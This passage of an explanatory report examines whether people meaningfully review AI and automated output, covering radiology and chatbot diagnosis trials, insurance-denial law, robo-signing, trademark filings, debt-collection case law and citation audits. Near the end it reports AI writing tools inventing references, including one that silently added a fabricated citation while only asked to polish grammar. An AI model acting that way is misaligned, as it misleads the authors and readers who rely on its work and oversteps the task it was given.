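In another experiment, published in March 2026, the same group asked 282 people to judge a radiologist who missed bleeding on a brain scan that the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions.

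The second result is encouraging because the jurors preferred the routine that also makes for better review. A hospital worried about lawsuits now has a reason to make radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's. The experiment can't show whether jurors cared about the order or just thought two looks were better than one. A majority also still blamed the radiologist who had looked twice.

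The earlier result is more troubling, because it suggests that liability can work against meaningful review. If jurors are lenient towards a doctor who agreed with an AI and harsh towards one who overruled it, the doctor's safest course is to agree. Patients never sue when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, so juries see only the overrides that went wrong. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, says that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI and causes patients unnecessary tests and anxiety.

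Evidence from Sweden and Germany suggests that doctors don't always give in to this pressure. Radiologists there rejected many of the AI's warnings, and the Swedish false-alarm rate stayed the same. But the radiologists in these studies didn't risk being sued in front of an American jury.

### Diagnosing with a chatbot's advice

A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark on a scan. The mark shows the radiologist where to look, but to check a diagnosis the doctor has to work through the patient's symptoms again.

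Qazi and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in a 2025 randomised trial, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

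Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, graded the answers. Participants who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, so those who were misled had chosen to rely on it. The trial shows that even a 20-hour course warning about AI errors is not enough to make doctors catch them. The course may still have helped, since every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have done worse. But the result is a bad sign for rules like the EU's, which rely on overseers being aware of automation bias.

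Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Access to the model may have helped so little because the doctors stuck to their first impressions or asked it poor questions, but the researchers didn't test these explanations.

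Both trials used models that are now well out of date, and current ones would make fewer mistakes on the same cases. But a doctor who must approve the result still can't easily tell which answers are wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) suggests that the people who gain most from AI advice are also badly placed to judge it. Good suggestions helped less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists, but the less experienced doctors lost most of that benefit when the model's answers were biased.

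### California's rule on who may refuse treatment

Health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and many use software to sort the requests. California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 (SB 1120) added rules about AI. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, said in a California State Senate statement that AI "should not be the final say" on a patient's care.

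*California SB 1120* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, prohibits software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on the basis of medical necessity. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Any AI tool an insurer uses in the process must also account for the individual patient and cannot rely only on group data.

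The ban does not mention approvals. Another sentence in the law reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, which could cover approvals, but the law is plainly aimed mainly at refusals. It requires a human decision where a mistake is most likely to hurt the patient and allows the insurer to approve care quickly. Few of the other rules that require a named human distinguish between harmful and harmless outcomes in this way.

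When an insurer refuses a request, its letter to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible. This is useful because a doctor who calls to ask why her patient can't have an operation will soon find out whether that clinician has read the file.

The law has weaknesses too. It requires the clinician to consider the file but doesn't say for how long, so a reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after a glance can claim to have considered everything. The state can fine an insurer for each violation, including each missed deadline. An insurer normally has five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. A late decision is easier to prove than a careless one because its date shows the delay, so an insurer trying to avoid fines has more reason to hurry its reviewers than to slow them down.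 The reviewers also work for the insurer, which saves money when they refuse a request.

California also requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and open the tools to inspection, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025). These checks can reveal problems that a person who sees one case at a time would miss. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted. When outside researchers tested it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been responding to those alerts one by one without anyone recognising how poor the model was. A reviewer at an insurer could likewise make a reasonable decision in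 every file and never notice that the software marks far too many requests from one group of patients for refusal.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed comparable laws in 2025. There is little evidence yet on whether insurers comply. California insurers file their written review policies with the state, and the California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* for 2026 refer insurers to the guidance on AI. But these policies show only what insurers have told their reviewers to do. The state's regulators do not appear to have published figures on how long reviewers spend on each refusal or how often they reject the software's recommendation. Without such figures, it is hard to tell a clinician who studies each file from one who signs refusals in bulk, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did before the law passed.

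### Where doctors check and where they approve by default

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. The evidence fits this, although nobody has tested it directly. Radiologists in Sweden and Germany could compare each warning with the image, often after forming their own view, and they rejected a large share of the warnings. The doctors in Biro's experiment had a fluent and usually correct reply, and to find the error they had to ask what the reply had left out. Many approved it by default. Diagnosis with a chatbot seems closer to the messages than to the mammograms, because wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they could reason for themselves. The law requires real checking of insurance refusals, but nobody outside the companies can see whether it happens.

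Sánchez warns against judging how carefully doctors check the AI's work only by how often they overrule it. A low rate could mean that the doctors aren't looking or that the AI is nearly always right. Planted errors, like those in the messages and the Pakistani cases, are more informative because someone knows the correct answer.

The same radiologist may also check some work closely and approve other work with little scrutiny. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that triggered the safety net and 16 seconds for those the AI had tagged as normal. Sixteen seconds for four images is not necessarily careless, because an expert can recognise a healthy breast quickly and the researchers had no comparable times for radiologists working without AI. But if the AI wrongly tags a scan as normal, the patient depends mainly on that short reading to catch the error.

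## Signing in bulk without reading, and the legal tests for a nominal signature

Some people have signed legal documents faster than anyone could read them. Most of the known cases predate generative AI. In each, software or a back office prepared the documents in bulk, and a person's signature gave them legal effect. A company can now do the same more cheaply by having an AI system draft the documents.

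### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender normally supports its case with an *affidavit*, a written statement in which somebody swears to facts they personally know. After house prices collapsed, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of affidavits. Several relied on *robo-signing*, which the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes as having a few people sign large numbers of such documents.

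The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led the document processing team at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 he testified in a Maine case that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. At 10,000 a month, a full-time employee has about a minute for each document. Stephan's job was to check the paperwork for accuracy and legal justification, but the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* says he admitted that he never read it. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that neither he nor his team verified the information, and that he signed without the notary the law required.

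Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed for Chase, testified that she did not know the facts herself but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An affidavit is supposed to be based on the signer's own knowledge of the facts.

The practice came to light because lawyers in foreclosure cases questioned the people whose names were on the affidavits. In a Florida deposition in December 2009, cited in a law-review article by Liddell and Liddell, Stephan admitted to signing about 10,000 documents a month. GMAC's parent company, Ally, did not halt evictions until September 2010, when it did so in 23 states. In a statement printed in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), GMAC stressed that foreclosure begins only after many months of missed payments. Most of the borrowers probably did owe the money, but courts relied on the affidavits to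 separate them from people whose payments the company had recorded wrongly, and Stephan wasn't checking for those errors.

In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Much of it went to helping struggling borrowers, such as by reducing what they owed. The companies also agreed that people who swore to facts in foreclosure cases would first review the records. The law already required those people to have personal knowledge of the facts, so the settlement mainly added outside monitoring of whether the companies complied.

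### Cigna's refusals in batches

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months of the previous year. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna's PxDx system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. "We literally click and submit," the doctor told the reporters, as quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

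The report began with a patient, van Terheyden, who received a vaguely worded refusal signed by a medical director, Cheryl Dopke, and suspected that she had taken little care over it. Internal records showed that Dopke had refused about 60,000 claims in one month, according to the text reprinted by the North Dakota Legislature (2025). Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

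Well before California's SB 1120 added rules about software, many states required an insurer's doctors to review a claim before refusing it for medical reasons. Regulators told ProPublica they expected doctors to examine the patient's records and use their expertise.

Cigna called the report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. It has said that PxDx covers relatively cheap tests and procedures, and that it doesn't stop anyone from getting care because doctors use it only after the patient has been treated. In court, Cigna argued that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the process, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

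This defence has some merit. PxDx compares the code for a procedure with the codes for diagnoses that Cigna accepts as justifying it. If a claim fails only because the codes don't match, a doctor may have little to add. But Cigna could have told patients that the codes didn't match, instead of sending a refusal on medical grounds over a doctor's name. A patient who believes a doctor has studied the file is less likely to suspect a coding mistake. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a congressional committee, suggested that patients might be paying for care their policies should cover. She pointed to other Cigna refusals, of which about 80% were overturned, according to ProPublica.

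Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, according to Courthouse News. Under the insurance plans, a "medical director" would decide whether care was necessary, and Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* explains that Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it had discretion to let an algorithm decide. He was ruling on the patients' allegations, before a trial. In its answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

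### Lawyers who lent their names to trademark filings

Since August 3, 2019, the USPTO has required trademark applicants based abroad to have a US-licensed attorney. The rule is unusual because the Office adopted it partly to make a person check the work. It wanted more accurate filings and expected the attorneys to review *specimens*, the photographs or other material showing that an applicant really sells goods under the mark.

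Some attorneys provided little more than their names. The USPTO's *Final Order* in the case of Shan Zhu sets out facts he agreed to. Zhu joined the New York bar in 2018 and began representing trademark applicants around August 2019. By January 2024 he was the attorney of record in over 12,200 applications. He had two non-lawyer assistants and received clients in bulk from filing agencies in China.

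That comes to about 11 new applications per working day. A lawyer who did nothing else could have given each one about 40 minutes, so the volume alone doesn't prove that he read none of them. The signatures are stronger evidence. USPTO rules require signatories to type their own electronic signatures, but the agencies' staff repeatedly typed Zhu's for him. Investigators found 470 documents that someone else had signed in his name. The USPTO had emailed receipts for 391 of these documents to Zhu's address, and he ignored or failed to review those receipts.

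Zhu did sign many declarations himself, stating under penalty of perjury that specimens showed marks in real use. Some of the specimens were pictures of another company's goods with the brand name added digitally. Several times, after an examiner had pointed out the problem, he submitted another false specimen in the same application.

The USPTO noticed in its filing system that one of the agencies, Huanyee, had used a single account to enter signatures for both an applicant in China and Zhu in New York. In a 2021 sanctions order, the USPTO found that Huanyee had been involved in more than 15,000 trademark matters and terminated the pending applications the agency had filed. Zhu later accepted a ten-month suspension. While on probation he must search the trademark database every two weeks for applications that name him and report any he didn't know about.

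Other agencies acted without a lawyer's cooperation. According to JD Supra's *MarkIt to Market* (2022), the USPTO accused one group of using a dead attorney's name and of listing a "Jackson George", for whom no record exists, on over 2,500 applications or registrations. The biggest case concerned Seller Growth, a Chinese firm that, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations*, contracted with US attorneys to use their credentials. In August 2025 the Office terminated more than 52,000 of Seller Growth's applications and registrations, according to the law firm Leydig.

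These penalties have not ended the practice. Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm* (2026) reports that the USPTO threatened Huanyee with sanctions again in January 2026, this time over more than 19,000 submissions. The Office can suspend a lawyer in New York but has much less power over the agency in Shenzhen that prepares the filings.

### Meaningful attorney involvement

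American debt collection law has the most developed test for a nominal signature. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors to mislead debtors, including by falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. Courts have concluded that a lawyer's signature is misleading if the lawyer had no "meaningful involvement" in the case. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge Kevin McNulty (2014) traced how the courts reached that conclusion.

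In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection agency wrote to a woman about a $9.42 debt to a magazine publisher. The agency sent about a million such letters a year for that publisher, on its lawyer's letterhead and with a printed copy of his signature. He had approved the form letter and the computerised procedure but never saw the individual letters or the debtors' files. The Second Circuit held that his signature implied he had formed an opinion about how to handle the woman's case, which he had not.

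Debt collectors use a lawyer's name because it frightens people. Another appeals court wrote in 1996 that a debtor who gets a letter from an attorney "knows the price of poker has just gone up". In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), the lawyer did look at the debtors' data, for perhaps a few seconds per account. The court called this a "veneer" of compliance because he checked the data for errors without assessing for himself whether anybody owed the money.

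*Bock* extended the test from letters to lawsuits. Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000 on behalf of Midland, which had bought the debt. Staff and software had checked whether Bock was dead or bankrupt, whether his address was valid and whether it was too late to sue. Software then filled in a standard complaint and queued it for Ralph Gulko, the firm's only lawyer for such cases in New Jersey. Gulko saw the draft on one screen and a summary of the client's data on another. If they matched and nothing had raised a flag, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature.

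Gulko had Bock's complaint open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten. At four seconds each, reviewing them all would have taken about 45 minutes.

McNulty had no objection to automation, and wrote that the statute "does not mandate drudgery". He held that a lawyer's signature on a complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has:

1. drafted the complaint or carefully reviewed it; and
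2. made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it.

Gulko had done neither. Nobody at the firm had seen Bock's credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, though the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the debt. McNulty said he might have given the four seconds less weight if Gulko had learned what those documents contained in some other way.

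The missing review was itself the violation, whether or not the complaint was accurate, much as an engineer can break the rules by sealing a sound set of plans. Bock had settled the original lawsuit for $3,000, and he did not have to prove that he owed nothing. A signer who approves a thousand good AI-drafted documents without reading them has therefore taken the same risk as one who happens to approve a bad one.

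Bock's damages were $1,000, the statutory maximum. Pressler appealed. Two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, supported Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). The appeals court never decided whether four seconds was enough. A new Supreme Court ruling had made it harder to sue over a violation that causes no concrete harm, so Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, sent the case back for McNulty to consider whether Bock had the right to sue. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he did and said he would re-enter the judgment.

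Regulators have had trouble writing a general standard. The CFPB proposed a *safe harbour*, a set of steps that would protect a law firm from such claims, then dropped it in 2020, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020) explains. Both industry groups and consumer advocates had objected. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Debt Collection Rule Sets Up Long Fight for Attorneys* called the proposal so vague as to be meaningless. In earlier settlements with two firms, however, the agency had listed the exact documents a lawyer must review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Such a list is easier to write for credit card debts, which all involve much the same paperwork, than for legal work in general.

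### Meaningful human involvement in Europe

European courts ask a related question because the GDPR's Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may want to show that a person took part. The leading case, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells banks a score predicting whether someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

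The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan almost every time. Even if a bank employee approved the refusal, the score still fell under Article 22. The Court was worried about a gap in the law where SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

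The court in *Bock* examined what one lawyer did with one document, whereas the European court in *SCHUFA* examined how closely outcomes follow the machine's output. The European test can be applied without knowing how long anyone spent reading. Under that test, the Swedish radiologists who rejected most of the AI's strongest warnings were clearly making their own decisions. But the European court did not say how closely a bank must follow the score for the score to count as the decision.

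Spain's AEPD requires reviewers to have authority and competence. The Dutch data protection authority added working conditions in its 2025 guidance, warning that time pressure or software design can reduce a reviewer's part to a formality. In a briefing on human oversight the same year, the European Data Protection Supervisor cautioned against assuming that a person's presence makes an automated decision safe. None of this guidance sets a minimum time per decision, which is probably wise because the same law can cover both parking permit requests and asylum refusals.

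### Signs that nobody has read the document

The American cases and the European guidance point to five signs of a nominal signature. Each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very little time per item | Gulko's four seconds | The signer already knew the case, or the item is simple |
| The signer didn't open the file | Cigna's doctors, as reported | The decision depends only on a fact shown on the screen |
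| Almost nothing rejected | Gulko approved 98.5% of a day's complaints | Earlier checks had removed the bad ones |
| Lack of relevant knowledge | Cottrell, who relied on her staff's knowledge | The signature vouches only for a procedure the signer does know |
| Dependence on whoever prepared the work | Zhu, whose clients came through the agencies that filed for him | The signer can afford to turn work away |

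Access to the file is probably the most useful of these signs. Fast review can reflect expertise, and a low rejection rate can reflect good drafting, but nobody can check a document against evidence they haven't seen. Access is also easy to verify because most software records who opened a file and when. Competence is the least useful sign in these cases. Gulko was an experienced lawyer and Cigna's reviewers were doctors, but their training made no difference to files they didn't open.

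As AI systems summarise files for reviewers, it will become harder to judge what counts as access. Gulko compared two screens of data that the client had supplied, so a mistake in that data would have appeared on both. A reviewer who checks an AI-written letter against an AI-written summary of the same file has a similar problem. If the system overlooked a page in the medical record, the letter and the summary may still agree.

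Several signs that a signature was nominal are much stronger evidence together than one alone. A regulator who finds a two-second approval should ask what the signer already knew. If the signer had approved thousands of others at the same speed without opening a file, there is little doubt that the signature was nominal.

### Blaming the person who signed

When bulk signing goes wrong, the signer may be the wrong person to punish. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447,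 which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. They had relied on automation for years and had little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

The idea fits Stephan well. He became the face of robo-signing, but GMAC had one team process thousands of affidavits a month, and an employee who insisted on reading each one would have fallen far behind. Zhu is a poor fit because he ran his own firm and could have taken fewer clients. Gulko falls between them, since he did the reviewing himself but within a process that his firm described to the court as its "secret sauce".

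One reply is that someone who has lost a home or been refused treatment needs a person or company to hold responsible. If everyone involved can blame the software or each other, the victim may get nothing. With a signature, it is at least clear who has to answer first, without a long inquiry into how the system works.

This is a good argument for clear liability, but it need not fall on the individual. Bock sued Pressler, not Gulko. Cigna's patients sued Cigna, and the mortgage companies paid for the 2012 settlement. Companies usually have more money than their employees, and they decide how many documents each person must sign. An individual penalty makes more sense for a professional like Zhu, who controlled his own workload and whose licence was what the agencies wanted.

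A signer's name also helps victims, even if the signer is never penalized. Lawyers could question Stephan under oath because he had signed the affidavits, and Dopke's name on a refusal letter gave van Terheyden someone to suspect. If GMAC's software had issued the affidavits in the company's name alone, the homeowners' lawyers would first have had to work out whom to question to learn that nobody had read them.

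## Why signers check or do not check: incentives, attention and expertise

Jeffrey Stephan could have read the foreclosure affidavits he signed at GMAC, but reading them took time, and until lawyers questioned him under oath, he had little to lose by skipping it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates when a signer will check if they weigh only the time it takes and what they could lose by not checking.

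### An illustrative model of the decision to check

A signer who cares only about personal cost checks a document when

p × d × q × S > c

The letters stand for:

- p, the chance that the document contains a serious error;
- d, the chance that checking finds the error;
- q, the chance that somebody traces an error to the signer if it gets through;
- S, what the signer then loses, including fines, clients and reputation;
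- c, the cost of checking, which is mostly time.

A signer who doesn't check expects to lose p × q × S. A signer who checks spends c and still misses some errors, so the expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × q × S. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule above.

Suppose a lawyer needs two hours at $300 an hour to check an AI-drafted brief, so c is $600. Checking finds 90% of serious errors. Somebody traces half of the errors that get through, and each traced error costs the lawyer $10,000. If 20% of drafts contain a serious error, checking saves the lawyer an expected $900 per brief, which is more than the $600 it costs. The lawyer therefore checks, and 2% of briefs go out with a serious error. Then the firm buys a better AI system that makes a serious error in 2% of drafts. Checking would now save an expected $90, so the lawyer stops, and 2% of briefs still go out with a serious error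 even though the AI makes a tenth as many.

A smaller improvement would have made things worse, because the lawyer stops checking once the error rate falls below about 13.3% and then catches none of the remaining errors.

| Drafts with a serious error | What checking saves the signer | Does the signer check? | Documents that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $900 | Yes | 2% |
| 14% | $630 | Yes | 1.4% |
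| 13% | $585 | No | 13% |
| 5% | $225 | No | 5% |
| 2% | $90 | No | 2% |
| 0.5% | $22.50 | No | 0.5% |

Real signers wouldn't change their habits so suddenly, partly because they have to guess the error rate from experience. A lawyer who has stopped checking sees only the errors that other people report, so the lawyer's guess may be too low.

Errors also harm people other than the signer. Suppose each error costs clients and others $100,000. At an error rate of 2%, a $600 check prevents an expected $1,800 of harm, so it is still worth doing. Checking would remain worthwhile for society until the error rate fell to about 0.7%. To make a selfish lawyer check at 2%, the penalty would have to rise from $10,000 to about $67,000, or the cost of checking would have to fall below $90.

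### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

The model predicts that people will check less when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested a similar prediction on professional recruiters. In his own model, a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and can either trust it or spend effort to learn the truth. A better AI more often leaves the recruiter nearly certain, so the recruiter investigates less. Decisions are less accurate with such an AI than with a useless one, because a recruiter with a useless AI always investigates and is always right, unless the AI is perfect and nobody needs to investigate.

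For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick the candidates who were good at maths. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which candidates were. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate their AI was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

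Recruiters working alone spent about 20 seconds on each application, as did those using the 85% accurate AI. Those using the 75% accurate AI took about ten seconds longer. Recruiters followed the more accurate AI's advice in roughly 74% of cases, compared with 53% for the less accurate one.

Recruiters paid less attention to the applications when they had the better of the two imperfect AIs, as the model predicted. But the model also predicted that recruiters with no AI would work hardest, and they didn't. Perhaps it takes extra time to weigh a recommendation that is often wrong.

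The effect on accuracy is much less certain. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* reports that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed those with the better one, and calls the results "clear and striking". Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision about 75% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with the better AI, a gap that could easily be chance. The weaker AI's group also did better on a scale that included how confident they were, but that difference was only borderline significant statistically. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

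### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

The model also treats d as fixed, so a signer who checks finds the same share of errors however rare they are. But experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for targets in cluttered images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that volunteers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem.

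Expert radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were too few to make cancer noticeably more common in that work. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in normal work, while six radiologists who later read the same 100 mammograms in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers, missed 12%, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study. The radiologists had agreed to take part, so they knew that test cases might turn up.

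Extremely rare targets are even harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People became much more willing to conclude that nothing was there, but not reliably worse at telling a target from its surroundings. The researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The effect was larger when the experimenter told people after every image whether they had been right. Signers rarely get such prompt feedback,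 so many laboratory figures probably overstate the problem for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weaker results were never published.

In the lawyer's case, suppose d falls from 88% to 70%, as it did for the radiologists, while the error rate falls from 20% to 2%. If the lawyer keeps checking, the share of briefs that go out wrong falls from 2.4% to 0.6%, a fourfold improvement from an AI that makes a tenth as many errors. A check would still prevent $1,400 of expected harm at a cost of $600.

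Higher stakes for the searcher help only partly. In the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity affected performance more than reward did when the two conflicted. A larger S might therefore make signers look harder without fully restoring their attention. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that most of the remedies his group tried in the laboratory did not work.

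Reading a document differs somewhat from searching an image, but a reader who waits for something to look wrong, as David Cooper did with the Overstock briefs, is in much the same position as the searchers in these experiments. A lawyer who tries to open every cited case depends less on suspicion, because the attempt will fail if the case doesn't exist.

### Authors who are answerable but seldom checked

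Scientific papers show what can happen when q is low. Their named authors are answerable for the contents, but no opposing lawyer looks up the references. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two others, 2026), a letter to the medical journal The Lancet, reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Software compared their 97.1 million references with several databases and flagged those whose titles matched no existing publication. Reviewers checked a sample of the software's results and found that 91% were correct.

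In one audit, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The cause can't be determined from the audit, as Practical Neurology notes, and some of the references may come from deliberate fraud. But the sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. If the remaining 1.6% is a rough measure of q, authors have almost no incentive to check. With the lawyer's other numbers, an author whose AI made a serious error in 20% of papers would expect to save only $29 by checking. The real q is probably higher, because publishers take time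 to act and journals catch some invented references before publication. But being caught may lead only to a correction, which costs the author much less than $10,000.

A second audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and tracked invented ones through the stages where someone might have caught them. Because some genuine references never match a database, the researchers measured how much the unmatched share had risen since before AI writing tools became common. They estimated that authors would add about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Nearly 79% of such references got past the moderators of arXiv, a large site for papers not yet peer reviewed. When biologists' early drafts later appeared in journals, 85% of the unmatched references were still there.

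The two audits produced very different counts of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the biomedical papers in one archive gained over 8,000 in August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in the same archive in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from their methods. Topaz's team checked only references that had a PubMed identification number, which an invented paper would often lack, so their figure of one in 277 is probably an undercount.

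Most of the affected papers that Topaz found had only one or two invented references, which suggests carelessness more than fraud. Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz began the audit after a journal queried a reference in one of his own papers. Topaz studies AI in healthcare and knew that AI systems invent sources, but he had used an AI tool for polishing tasks such as grammar and formatting, and it had added an invented reference without telling him. He had no reason to expect that kind of error, so his estimate of p would have been close to zero.

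Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated material mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. But a higher q doesn't guarantee better work. Naming audit partners makes it easier to trace a bad audit to a person, yet studies of that change had mixed results. Lawyers face a much higher q than scientists, and known court cases have fallen since early 2026, though better AI may be the main reason.

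### Work the signer cannot judge

A penalty can plausibly make an author look up a reference, which takes a few minutes and little expertise, but it can't make a signer recognise an error beyond their knowledge. Suppose the lawyer in the example signs a brief on an unfamiliar technical subject and would find only 10% of the serious errors. Even if 20% of the drafts are wrong, checking saves the lawyer just $100. The penalty would have to exceed $60,000 to make checking worthwhile, and the lawyer would still miss 90% of the serious errors. A sensible lawyer facing that penalty would hire an expert or turn the work down.

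Zhao and colleagues offer indirect evidence that expertise matters. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than authors on comparable papers. Authors who know a field well may be more likely to notice an unfamiliar title attributed to a colleague they know, but the difference could also arise because newer researchers use AI more. Bove concludes that experts are no less likely to be fooled, but his examples show only that they can be. Papers by small teams also had higher rates of invented references, so coauthors may catch some errors, although the five lawyers who signed the Overstock briefs missed the errors in them.

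In medical experiments, wrong AI advice lowered doctors' scores, which shows that even a trained reviewer may accept an error. A reviewer can also make correct work worse, a possibility the model leaves out. Collins points out that the better AI in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have been right 85% of the time on its own. Accuracy fell to about 74% when recruiters made the final decision. The recruiters were attentive enough to overrule the AI, but not good enough at judging maths ability from a CV to do so well.

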